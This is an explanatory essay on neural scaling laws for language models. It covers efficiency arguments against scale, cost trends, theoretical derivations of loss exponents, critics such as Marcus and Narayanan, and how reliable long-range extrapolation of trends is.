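The best-known argument that scale is losing its value also rests on efficiency gains. The computer scientist Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asked whether bigger is always better. A later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Hooker expects future gains to come more from inference compute, synthetic data and better interfaces than from added parameters. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* repeats the main examples: Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of the parameters. Hooker also finds a systematic trend of smaller models outperforming larger ones over two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

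The number of parameters is a poor measure of scale in these comparisons. BLOOM's developers trained it on 366 billion tokens, about two per parameter, far too few by the Chinchilla rule. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, using nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM. Replacing an undertrained large model with a thoroughly trained small one can be a good use of compute, as the scaling law implies.

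Falcon 180B is a better example for Hooker because it was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about five times as much compute as Llama-3 8B. If both models had been trained with the same recipe, the Chinchilla refit would predict a reducible loss of 0.11 for Falcon and 0.20 for Llama. Llama's better scores must therefore come from better data, methods or post-training. That is good evidence that methods improved, but it can't show that Falcon's developers gained little from scale, because nobody trained a small Falcon with Meta's recipe or a 180-billion-parameter Llama. Meta did use one recipe at several sizes for Llama 3.1, and the larger models scored higher on the ECI, though with signs of diminishing returns.

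Another weakness of the leaderboard trend is that it compares each large model with the best small model available at the time, and the best of many small models will fairly often beat an ordinary large one.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tested this more systematically, using 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 to separate the effect of training compute from those of release date and developer. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance. Below the frontier, shared progress in methods and the developers' own techniques mattered much more. This fits Hooker's examples, which are nearly all from below the frontier. But it does not show that returns at the frontier are high, because even a shallow scaling law can account for most of the differences between models when they differ enormously in compute.

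Small models have also improved partly through distillation from large ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* cites distillation as one reason, along with longer training. If developers stopped training large models because small ones had become so good, the small ones would lose this source of improvement.

### Will the leaders' advantage shrink?

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT accept the scaling laws and reach a conclusion similar to Hooker's. Murray, in *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, describes their simulation of two developers. One increases its computing budget about 3.6-fold every year, and the other always spends $1,000. The first pulls ahead for about five years, and then the gap steadily narrows.

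This follows from the floor in the formula. Suppose a rich and a poor developer both start with models that have a reducible loss of 0.40. The rich developer cuts this loss by 40 percent a year, and the poor one, who still benefits from cheaper chips and better methods, cuts it by 20 percent. The gap between the models is 0.08 after one year, peaks at about 0.12 after three, and falls to 0.04 after ten. By then both are near the floor, and the rich developer can barely reduce its loss any further.

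The same lead keeps growing when measured as a ratio. The poorer developer's reducible loss is 1.3 times the other's after one year, 2.4 times after three and 18 times after ten. Which measure matters depends on what people want from the models. A difference of 0.04 may be imperceptible in fluent conversation, but the ratio may matter more on long tasks where any mistake means failure. Under the simple formula for independent errors, the length of task that a model can finish half the time is inversely proportional to its loss per step. If the loss per step fell in line with the reducible loss, the richer developer's model could handle tasks 18 times as long after ten years. The prediction that the lead will shrink therefore depends on an assumption about how loss affects usefulness, which the scaling law doesn't provide.

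Murray's real-world example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched much larger systems after training that cost about $6 million, while GPT-4's reportedly cost hundreds of millions. R1 came out almost two years after GPT-4, so the comparison mostly shows how much methods had improved. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. A steady delay of that length is evidence that capabilities spread quickly, but for the lead to shrink as the simulation predicts, the delay would have to make less and less practical difference.

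### Returns per FLOP, per dollar and per year

Returns per FLOP diminish under any power law, even as chips get cheaper. The return on a dollar can still improve, because each year a dollar buys more FLOP and better methods get more out of each FLOP. In the table above, a developer with a constant budget and methods that improve threefold a year halves the reducible loss in 2.6 years, while halving it immediately would take 49 times the money. Progress per year also depends on how fast budgets grow.

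Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Chips account for only a small part of this decline. Their performance per dollar improved 1.49-fold a year, so the remaining decline, nearly ninefold a year, came from smaller models, better methods and software, and lower profit margins.

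*The Price of Progress* (2025) had earlier estimated that prices fell five- to tenfold a year. It attributed about a threefold annual fall to algorithms alone, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's post, argues that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be subsidizing some of the fall. Another reader doubts that the cost of finished work has fallen nearly as fast, because it includes failed attempts and paying people to check the results.

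The price also falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. Their figure measures how quickly an existing capability becomes cheaper to use and excludes the cost of training the next model. *The Price of Progress* found that top scores came from increasingly expensive models even as the price of older scores fell sharply.

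## Theories of why loss falls as a power law

Estimates of how much compute further progress will need assume that loss keeps following a power law with the exponents fitted so far. A fit alone doesn't explain why an exponent has the value it does, or why it should hold for larger models. Since 2020, several groups have tried to derive the law. With a correct derivation, developers should also be able to work out whether they can improve the exponent or only the constant in front of it. Improving the exponent would save more compute the further they scale.

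### Dividing the data more finely

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) bases its explanation on the geometry of the data. A passage may contain thousands of tokens, but the information that helps predict the next token may vary in a much smaller number of independent ways, d. The data then lie on a d-dimensional surface, called the data manifold, and the model has to learn the right prediction at each point.

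Suppose a model cuts a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 into small cubes with sides of length s. There are N = s^(−d) of them, and if each takes a fixed number of parameters, N is proportional to the size of the model. With one constant prediction in each small cube, the error is proportional to s. The loss grows with the square of the error, so it is proportional to s². Many networks do better because they fit a sloping straight piece in each cube, which makes the error proportional to s² and the loss proportional to s⁴. Substituting s = N^(−1/d) gives

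reducible loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

In two dimensions, quadrupling the number of parameters cuts the loss to a sixteenth, while in 50 dimensions, halving the loss takes about 5,800 times as many parameters.

Sharma and Kaplan already knew the exponent for language, 0.076, when they proposed this formula. But they could measure d separately, so the theory could still have failed. They estimated d from the distances between a network's internal representations of different inputs. A point's second-nearest neighbor is more than 1.5 times as far away as its nearest one 44 percent of the time in two dimensions, but only 0.03 percent of the time in 20 dimensions.

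The formula worked well for small networks trained to imitate other networks with 2 to 19 inputs, and for a simple image classifier. It did less well for language. An exponent of 0.076 implies 53 dimensions, but measurements on a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters gave at least 90. The theory allows this gap because 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent, and data with a simple structure can be easier to learn. If a problem splits into independent parts, only the part with the most dimensions should matter. The measurements are also unreliable above about 20 dimensions. Representations taken from a single passage gave a dimension of only about 7, so a single number may not describe text.

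Adding a loss floor, which the theory requires for text, widens the mismatch. The Chinchilla refit's exponent of 0.348 for parameters implies fewer than 12 dimensions. The lower limit still holds, but it is too loose to predict how fast language models improve.

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues applied the same reasoning to data. As the number of training examples D grows, the distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the loss again follows a power law with an exponent proportional to 1/d. They also described what happens when the model stays the same size and the data keep growing. The gap between the loss and that model's limit then shrinks as 1/D, regardless of the data. The link between the exponent and the measured dimension was less clear on real image datasets than in artificial tests.

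Succi and colleagues argue from 4/d that any data set with more than 40 dimensions must have an exponent below 0.1, and that rough data would have an even smaller one. If a quantity changes by s^h over a distance s, with h below 1, they estimate an exponent of 4h/d. For the velocity of a turbulent fluid, h is about 1/3. But they describe 4/d as a lower bound, so the actual exponent could be larger. Language seems to have more than 90 dimensions, yet its exponent for parameters is about 0.35 once the floor is subtracted.

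### Learning skills in order of frequency

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives a power law from a learner that only memorizes. The learner stores every labelled item it sees and makes errors only on items it hasn't seen. After n examples, it has probably seen most items with a frequency well above 1/n, so most of its errors come from rarer ones. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, known as Zipf's law. If the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to i^(−(1+a)), the error falls as n^(−a/(1+a)).

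Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replace the items with skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. Suppose each prediction requires one skill, each skill lowers the loss by the same amount where it applies, and the k-th skill has a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)). A model with the first n skills still does badly wherever it needs one of the others. Their total frequency is roughly the area under the frequency curve beyond n:

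∫ₙ^∞ k^(−(1+a)) dk = n^(−a)/a

The reducible loss therefore falls as n^(−a). The table uses a = 0.348, the exponent for parameters from the Chinchilla refit.

| Skills learned | Frequency of the last skill learned | Predictions that need a skill not yet learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 71% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 36% |
| 100 | 0.058% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.0026% | 7.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.00012% | 3.4% |

Once a model has learned the first few skills, learning ten times as many cuts the reducible loss to about 45 percent of its previous value. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, a model ten times as large can learn ten times as many skills, so the exponent for parameters is a.

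Data works differently from parameters, because a model needs to see a minimum number of examples of each skill, and rarer skills take more text. With a = 0.348, learning ten times as many skills takes 22 times as much data. The exponent for tokens is then a/(1+a) = 0.258, using the same formula as in Hutter's model, whereas the refit gave 0.366. The theory always gives a smaller exponent for tokens than for parameters, but the exponent for tokens was larger in both the refit and Kaplan and colleagues' results.

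Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to show that the mechanism can work. It had 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law, and in each, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. Networks learned each subtask quite suddenly, but the average loss across all subtasks fell smoothly as a power law.

The evidence from language is much weaker. Across six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, the exponent for parameters was 0.083, so skill frequencies should fall with a slope of −1.08 on log axes. The seventh and largest model did not fit the trend. To look for skills, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would change its parameters in similar ways if it were trained on them. Many groups made sense, such as tokens that continued a numbered sequence. Group sizes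 fell with a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

That result fits the prediction, but it would fit an exponent of 0.348 equally well, where the expected slope is −1.35. These exponents differ fourfold, so a test that can't distinguish between them provides little support for either. Most tokens also became gradually easier to predict over several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues can explain this by assuming that most predictions use many skills, but they acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

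*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a more recent model in this tradition. The model predicts each token from the previous one alone and assumes that token frequencies follow Zipf's law. The paper derives a formula for how loss depends on the network's width, and the formula closely matches experiments on two collections of real text. However, the model is far simpler than a large language model, and it isolates the effect of limited width.

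### Storing more features than there are dimensions

Limited width also matters if a model learns every feature of the data but can't store them separately. The model represents each feature, such as a word or a concept, as a direction in a space with m dimensions, where m is the model's width. At most m directions in this space can be perpendicular. If the model represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

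In a model of width m, the squared overlaps between one feature's direction and m perpendicular axes always add up to 1, so they average 1/m. If the other features' directions are spread evenly, their squared overlaps with that direction also average 1/m. When one feature is active, these overlaps make the model respond slightly as if the others were active too. The loss from this interference is proportional to the squared overlap, so doubling the width halves it.

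Liu, Liu and Gore tested the argument in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) with a small network that compressed a list of features and then reconstructed it, varying how many features it stored. When it stored only the most common ones, the loss depended on how often the others appeared, as in the model of Michaud and colleagues. When it stored them all, the loss fell roughly as 1/m, even if the feature frequencies didn't follow a power law. Only very uneven frequencies changed the exponent.

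They then examined four families of open language models with up to about 70 billion parameters. The overlaps between the models' token directions shrank roughly as expected, and the part of the loss that depended on size fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla's models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are close to 1, though lower by about twice the stated error. Researchers had known the Chinchilla results for years, so this was an explanation after the fact. Wider models also tend to be deeper, so it is hard to attribute the whole improvement to width.

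*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) adds two more sources of error, one of which is depth, the number of layers. If the layers make similar corrections with independent errors, averaging them makes the resulting loss proportional to 1/depth. A network with width m and depth ℓ has N ≈ 12m²ℓ parameters. At the best shape, width and depth grow in proportion, so N grows as m³ and the loss falls as N^(−1/3).

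The other source of error is unfinished training. A language model's last step, the softmax, converts scores into probabilities. Making one token very likely requires large differences between the scores, which can slow training. Let g be the size of the scores and suppose the reducible loss falls as 1/g. The slope of the loss is then proportional to 1/g², and training increases g at a rate proportional to that slope, so g grows as the cube root of training time and the reducible loss falls as time^(−1/3). If each step uses new text, the same exponent applies to the number of training tokens. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) finds the same exponent in toy models when the softmax is inside attention, the part of a transformer that selects information from earlier tokens.

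If loss falls with an exponent of 1/3 for both parameters and tokens, the exponent for compute is 1/6. These values are close to those of the Chinchilla refit.

| | Liu and Gore | Chinchilla refit |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for parameters | 0.333 | 0.348 |
| Exponent for tokens | 0.333 | 0.366 |
| Exponent for compute | 0.167 | 0.178 |

The theory has no adjustable exponents, but it came after the data it explains. Liu and Gore also left out runs with too little training, arguing that the formula describes only large, well-trained models. The formula fit two other model families, Pythia and Farseer, but Pythia covers only a narrow range of widths and depths. Farseer's models all have the same proportions, so they can't test width and depth separately. The fits show that exponents of about a third are plausible, but other values might fit as well.

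### Calculating the exponent from the text

The theory that comes closest to a real prediction starts with measurements of the text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, ask how far back a model can usefully look. The correlation between two tokens n positions apart gets weaker with distance, roughly as n^(−β). With P training tokens, random noise in a measured correlation is about P^(−1/2). A model can detect the correlation only where it exceeds the noise, which gives a maximum useful distance of

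n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

Seeing more of the earlier text makes the next token less uncertain. If that uncertainty approaches its floor as n^(−γ), substituting n* for n gives

reducible loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

On TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88. Doubling the useful distance therefore takes 3.4 times the data and removes about 20 percent of the reducible loss. The predicted exponent is 0.185 ± 0.013 for TinyStories and 0.141 ± 0.025 for a set of Wikipedia articles. They calculated both exponents without using the loss curves they were predicting, although estimating γ did require a well-trained model.

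They trained small transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text, and the measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the uncertainty over most of the tested range. The theory also passed a second test. Loss curves for predictions from 1, 2, 3 or more tokens of context look quite different, but they nearly coincide when rescaled using β and γ. A wrong theory would be less likely to pass both tests than to match one slope.

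The main weakness of these experiments is their scale. The useful distance reached only a few tens of tokens, while current models train on trillions of tokens and can accept more than 100,000 at a time. The fits also seem to treat the loss floor as zero, so their exponents are more comparable with the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues found for tokens than with the refit's 0.366.

Cagnetta's theory gives each kind of text its own exponent, while Liu and Gore predict the same one for nearly all text. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) provides some support for Liu and Gore. According to Cagnetta and colleagues' description of that paper, loss followed a power law even when the training data were random walks on graphs with no explicit power law in them. Power-law data therefore can't be necessary in every case, though they may still determine the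 exponent for language. The two exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues predict are too close to distinguish the theories, since they differ by only 0.044, with a combined uncertainty of about 0.028. A better test would be to train the same models on several texts with very different values of γ/(2β), over a range wide enough to estimate the loss floor for each text.

### A law set by the scarcer resource

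*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* derives the loss floor and the exponents for data and parameters. It describes how strongly each token in an output depends on the others, averages this over the tasks in the training data, and breaks the result into patterns ranked by strength. The strength of the k-th pattern falls as k^(−ν), and its contribution to the prediction problem falls as k^(−μ).

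A model that has learned K patterns leaves a reducible loss proportional to K^(−(μ−1)), by the same sum as in the table of skills. The number it can learn from D tokens grows as D^(1/ν). On the parameter side, weaker patterns cost more to represent, and the total cost of the first K grows as K^(ν+1). Leaving out a factor for the architecture, the exponents are

(μ − 1)/ν for tokens and (μ − 1)/(ν + 1) for parameters

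The paper assumes these power laws and does not measure μ or ν for a real training set. It checks the result against the Chinchilla refit, where the parameter exponent is 0.95 times the token exponent, and calls this consistent with a moderately large ν. If the architectural factor is 1, the ratio requires ν to be about 19. The second pattern would then be half a million times weaker than the first, which is hard to believe of language. Errors in the fitted exponents allow smaller values of ν, so the comparison neither refutes nor confirms the theory.

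The combined law also takes the larger of a parameter term and a data term, where the Chinchilla formula adds them, so adding more of the plentiful resource has almost no effect. The paper presents the Chinchilla formula as the special case in which the terms are equal. At that point their sum is twice their maximum, so the two laws agree on the exponents but not on the constants.

Away from that point, the additive formula and the maximum rule make very different predictions. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the refit's two terms are about equal at 160 billion tokens. Training on 15 trillion tokens instead would lower the reducible loss from 0.34 to 0.21 under the additive formula, but would hardly lower it under the maximum rule with the same constants. The formula of Videau and colleagues is closer to the maximum rule than the additive formula is, but adding more of the plentiful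 resource still helps under it.

### Where the power law would end

All of these theories allow for a floor, and some also suggest why the power law might change before the loss reaches it. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that the data manifold might be shaped like a pancake, wide in some directions and thin in others. Small models could divide only the wide directions, but larger ones would have to divide the thin ones too. The effective number of dimensions would then rise, and the loss would fall more slowly with scale.

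Their theory also explains how a power law could hold across such a wide range of model sizes. In 50 dimensions, making the small cubes just a third shorter takes more than 600 million times as many parameters. The resolution could therefore have barely changed across all the language models built so far. If so, a long record of smooth scaling is weak evidence that the same law holds at much finer resolution.

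*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) predicts that loss will plateau if the power law in the data ends. In Hutter's model, error instead falls exponentially if the set of items is finite. The skill table shows why a finite set makes the fall faster. If only 10,000 skills existed, going from 100 to 1,000 learned skills would leave 31 percent of the reducible loss instead of 45 percent, and learning the remaining 9,000 would eliminate it. Loss would therefore fall faster than forecast just before it stopped improving. Researchers would need to know how far the power law in the data extends before they could predict either outcome.

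Cagnetta and colleagues expect their law to stop holding when the useful distance approaches the model's maximum context length. The exponent could also change earlier, because correlations in the Wikipedia text weaken in two stages and the predicted exponent comes from the first, which ends at about 32 tokens. If correlations fall faster beyond that distance, the exponent for larger data sets should be lower.

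Loss can also plateau when a developer scales only one dimension of the network. At the compute-optimal point in Liu and Gore's formula, data accounts for half of the reducible loss, width for a third and depth for a sixth. Adding layers without widening the network or training it longer could therefore remove at most a sixth of that loss. Liu, Liu and Gore point out that models between 70 and 700 billion parameters have grown mainly in depth, and argue that adding width is becoming an inefficient way to improve.

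### What could change the exponent?

In Sharma and Kaplan's theory, an architecture would scale better if it represented the same data in fewer dimensions. They expected most architectures to have similar exponents, and cited early results in which LSTMs and transformers differed only by a constant factor. Gundlach and colleagues later found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, which suggests that architecture can change the exponent.

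Hutter's theory and that of Michaud and colleagues both tie the exponent to how common different items or skills are in the training data, so a developer might improve it by changing the mixture of text. Bahri and colleagues found that the exponent changed a lot when they switched image collections or added noise to the images, but not when they merged the categories a classifier had to distinguish. Cagnetta and colleagues expect many deep networks to share the same exponent for a given text, but think shallow ones would do worse. Convolutional networks, which reuse the same pattern detector at every position, can do better than transformers on simplified artificial languages.

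Liu and Gore instead expect changes in data or architecture to affect only the constants, unless someone replaces a basic component such as the softmax. Constants are still worth improving, because with an exponent of 1/6, halving the constant for compute lowers loss as much as multiplying compute by 64. In the experiments with growing networks, the new recipe appeared to improve the exponent, which challenges their view. But over a short range, a better constant can look like a better exponent.

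Liu and Gore also argue that pretraining is limited by the number of training steps rather than by the supply of new text. If so, developers could keep lowering the loss by reusing a large and varied data set. Existing measurements support this only for the first few passes over the data, and the simple version of their law doesn't predict the weaker gains after that.

### From a loss curve to particular abilities

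A theory of the loss curve doesn't explain how a transformer works out an answer. Even the superposition account, which concerns the inside of the network, explains only how packing many features into limited space adds error. Knowing exactly how one trained model adds two numbers also wouldn't be enough to calculate how loss changes with scale.

Michaud and colleagues hoped to connect these two kinds of explanation. If a network consisted of separate skills, researchers could understand it by listing them, and could predict when each skill should appear from how often it helps to predict the training text. A skill that needs 1,000 examples and helps with one token in a billion would appear after about a trillion tokens. Their method found groups of similar predictions, but not the mechanisms behind them. It is also unclear how to count the uses of an ability such as proving a new theorem.

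*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* derives a more general connection, in which lower loss implies greater competence at individual skills and at combinations of them. It doesn't identify which practical abilities will appear at a given loss.

The closest recent work, *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), is an empirical study that tracked 91 simple tasks through the training of nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models learned copying first, then simple changes to words and finding facts in a passage, and then logic and arithmetic with several steps. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. The models usually learned tasks that combined two skills after they had learned the skills themselves.

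They could also predict how accuracy on a combined task would change during training without testing the model on it, using the model's internal representations and its results on related tasks. These predictions explained 68 to 84 percent of the variation on average, depending on the model. But the order held only when they defined success as reaching a fixed accuracy, not a fraction of the model's own best score. Models also differed in how much training they needed for each task. The study gives a rough order for simple abilities, but no formula for determining from a model's loss which ones it has.

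Such a formula may be impossible, at least for a single model, because chance affects when abilities appear. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined Pythia models of five sizes, each trained from ten random starting points. Some abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned the attention patterns that the task required, and the timing depended on the starting point. Two models with nearly the same loss can therefore have different abilities. A theory could still predict the probability that a model has an ability at a given loss, but none of these derivations does. Pachocki's list of the abilities that accompanied each loss at OpenAI only describes past models.

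## Whether a trend can be trusted without a theory of its cause

Nobody has yet confirmed any of these theories for a large language model, and some critics take this as a reason to distrust forecasts based on scaling laws. Different people have made different parts of their argument, which has four steps when put together:

1. Scaling laws are curves fitted to past results.
2. Nobody can derive them from how transformers work.
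3. If nobody knows what causes a regularity, it may end without warning.
4. Forecasts that extend scaling laws are therefore unreliable.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in November 2024 that scaling laws are "empirical generalizations, not physical laws" and will eventually run out. He expected the newer laws for post-training and inference compute to run out too, and thought they supported much weaker predictions. The original laws had seemed precise enough to justify a very expensive training run, but the newer ones predicted only some improvement of unknown size. He also guessed that longer reasoning would help most in closed domains such as mathematics, and much of the later evidence fits that guess.

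That June, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had argued that scaling laws describe only how well a model predicts text, whereas users care about what it can do, and that no known regularity determines which abilities will appear. They also argued that nothing in a trend line shows that it is about to flatten, so developers might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none.

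Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, make a similar distinction between loss and abilities. An experiment could refute the claim that error falls as a power law of compute. They think no experiment could refute the claim that new abilities emerge as error falls, because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when.

### What the critics have written since

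Before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Marcus wrote in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason* that "Scaling has run out (like I said it would)". This fairly described the loss of OpenAI's standard models at the time, but the loss of Anthropic's models was still falling, and both companies' model loss fell faster in 2026.

Marcus has since put more weight on money and on how much help the models need. In June 2026, *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) reported his view that the race for computing power will eventually hit a wall. On 13 November, he allowed in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) that models may be improving, but doubted that they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested. A week later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open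 problem in mathematics. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), Marcus called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing", but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months and that the result did not amount to human-level general intelligence.

These objections could all be correct while loss continues to follow its power law. The prediction of an eventual wall is also hard to test because it comes with no date or amount of compute. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) complains about people who promise to reconsider once AI does some dramatic thing, then name a new thing after AI does it. A critic can avoid this by saying in advance which result, by which date, would count against the prediction.

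Narayanan and Kapoor no longer base their argument on scaling. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Interest in the essay surged when GPT-5 disappointed many users. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) found this strange and suggested that people who came to agree with them because of GPT-5 might have misunderstood the thesis. In July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that AI capabilities in software engineering and AI research were advancing very rapidly, and added, "We're not AI skeptics." He still thinks his and Kapoor's account of how AI affects the economy is correct, unless something like AI improving itself causes a sharp break.

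### Does a forecast need a mechanism?

Researchers agree that scaling laws are fitted curves that existing theories explain only in part, but they disagree about how far this should limit trust in them. Two old rules about the planets show that a pattern without a known cause can be reliable or unreliable. In 1619 Johannes Kepler published the rule that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Astronomers found that the rule also worked for Jupiter's moons before Isaac Newton explained it in 1687. In the eighteenth century, astronomers noticed that the planets' distances from the Sun roughly double from one to the next, a pattern known as Bode's law. Uranus, discovered in 1781, fit both rules. Neptune, discovered in 1846, fit Kepler's but was more than a fifth closer to the Sun than Bode's law predicted.

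Scaling laws are more like Kepler's rule than Bode's law in that they have held in more than one setting. Kepler's rule had passed a test in a new setting before anyone could explain it, while Bode's law rested on a handful of planets in one solar system. Researchers have found scaling laws with different architectures and kinds of data, and Marin registered a forecast before training the model that confirmed it. The constants differ between training recipes, but the constant in Kepler's rule also differs between planets orbiting the Sun and moons orbiting Jupiter.

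Knowing the mechanism doesn't guarantee that a trend will continue. Narayanan and Kapoor give processor clock speed as one example of a trend that stopped abruptly. It rose for decades until the 2000s, when, they explain, manufacturers stopped competing on speed because further increases cost too much and no longer did much for overall performance. Engineers understood very well how processors worked, so the example shows that trends can stop suddenly, but not that they are more likely to do so when their cause is unknown.

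People who trust the trend mostly appeal to its record. In an interview that Marcus quotes, Sam Altman called OpenAI's early conviction that scaling would not stop a "religious level belief". Altman said of the later scaling results, "There was something really fundamental going on." In comments at Econlib, Gwern compares language models to computing in general, where each additional operation has become worth less over time but Moore's law continued.

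Gwern also gives a reason to expect the record to continue: developers work around obstacles when they have enough to gain. Between 2020 and 2022, many people claimed that language models had already used up all the text. Gwern points out that developers were then training on a few million books, while Google Books held closer to a few hundred million books' worth of text. They had also hardly begun to license archives or pay people to write. Gwern writes: "If there was demand for the data, supply would be found for it." This is a causal explanation, but it concerns the people and companies involved rather than transformers. It also suggests that the trend would stop when finding more inputs costs more than the improvement is worth, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the end of scaling will be a business decision.

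### One order of magnitude or five

A trend's past record supports a short extrapolation much better than a long one. In Fortune (2025), Marcus quotes the 2020 scaling paper's finding that some trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. Suppose we know only that one of these trends has held for seven tenfold steps. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, then gives a probability of 8/9, or 89 percent, that it will hold for one more step, and 8/13, or 62 percent, that it will hold for five more. The steps aren't independent trials, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

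Even if the power law holds throughout, curves that fit the same runs can predict different losses for larger ones, as Mlodozeniec and Frei found. The curve in the earlier example has a floor of 1.80, a starting reducible loss of 0.40 and an exponent of 0.18. A second curve with a floor of 1.75, a starting reducible loss of 0.45 and an exponent of 0.145 gives the same loss at the start and after a thousandfold increase in compute, and between those points the two differ by at most about 0.4 percent.

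| Compute, relative to the start | Loss, first curve | Loss, second curve | Extra compute the first curve needs for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (end of the data) | 1.915 | 1.915 | none |
| 10,000 (one order further) | 1.876 | 1.868 | 1.6 times |
| 100,000,000 (five orders further) | 1.815 | 1.781 | about 150 times |

The last column shows how much more compute is needed to reach the first curve's loss if that curve is correct rather than the second. One order of magnitude beyond the data, choosing the wrong curve causes a modest error in the compute budget. Five orders of magnitude beyond the data, the second curve predicts a loss below the first curve's floor, which no amount of compute could reach if the first curve were correct.

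If training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months and a 100,000-fold increase takes about seven years. At 2.5-fold a year, the same increases take two and a half years and more than twelve years. A developer who increases compute tenfold at a time can refit the curve after each run, and risks only the cost of one run if the trend breaks. But an investor who needs to know where AI will be in ten years can't wait for those corrections.

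### How well cost trends have held

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested forecasts of this kind on 62 older technologies, from transistors to beer, using 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each. They used a method called hindcasting, fitting each of six formulas to the data available at some point in the past and comparing its forecasts with what happened later. In one formula, a generalized version of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another, Wright's law, is a power law in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

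Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with the generalized Moore's law close behind. A formula combining both laws matched past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. Adding a second plausible cause had made the formula so flexible that it fit chance variation in the data.

Errors grew steadily as forecasts looked further ahead. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. Over those ten additional years, the typical error grew from a factor of two to a factor of about five.

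Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why errors grow in this way. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by a constant amount plus a random shock. Later years don't undo the shocks, so they accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the constant from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to

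τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend. With five yearly changes in the data, the expression is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 30 for one ten years ahead. The typical error is the square root of the expression, so it is five times as large at ten years as at one. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data go back, and beyond that point error in the estimated trend contributes more than future shocks.

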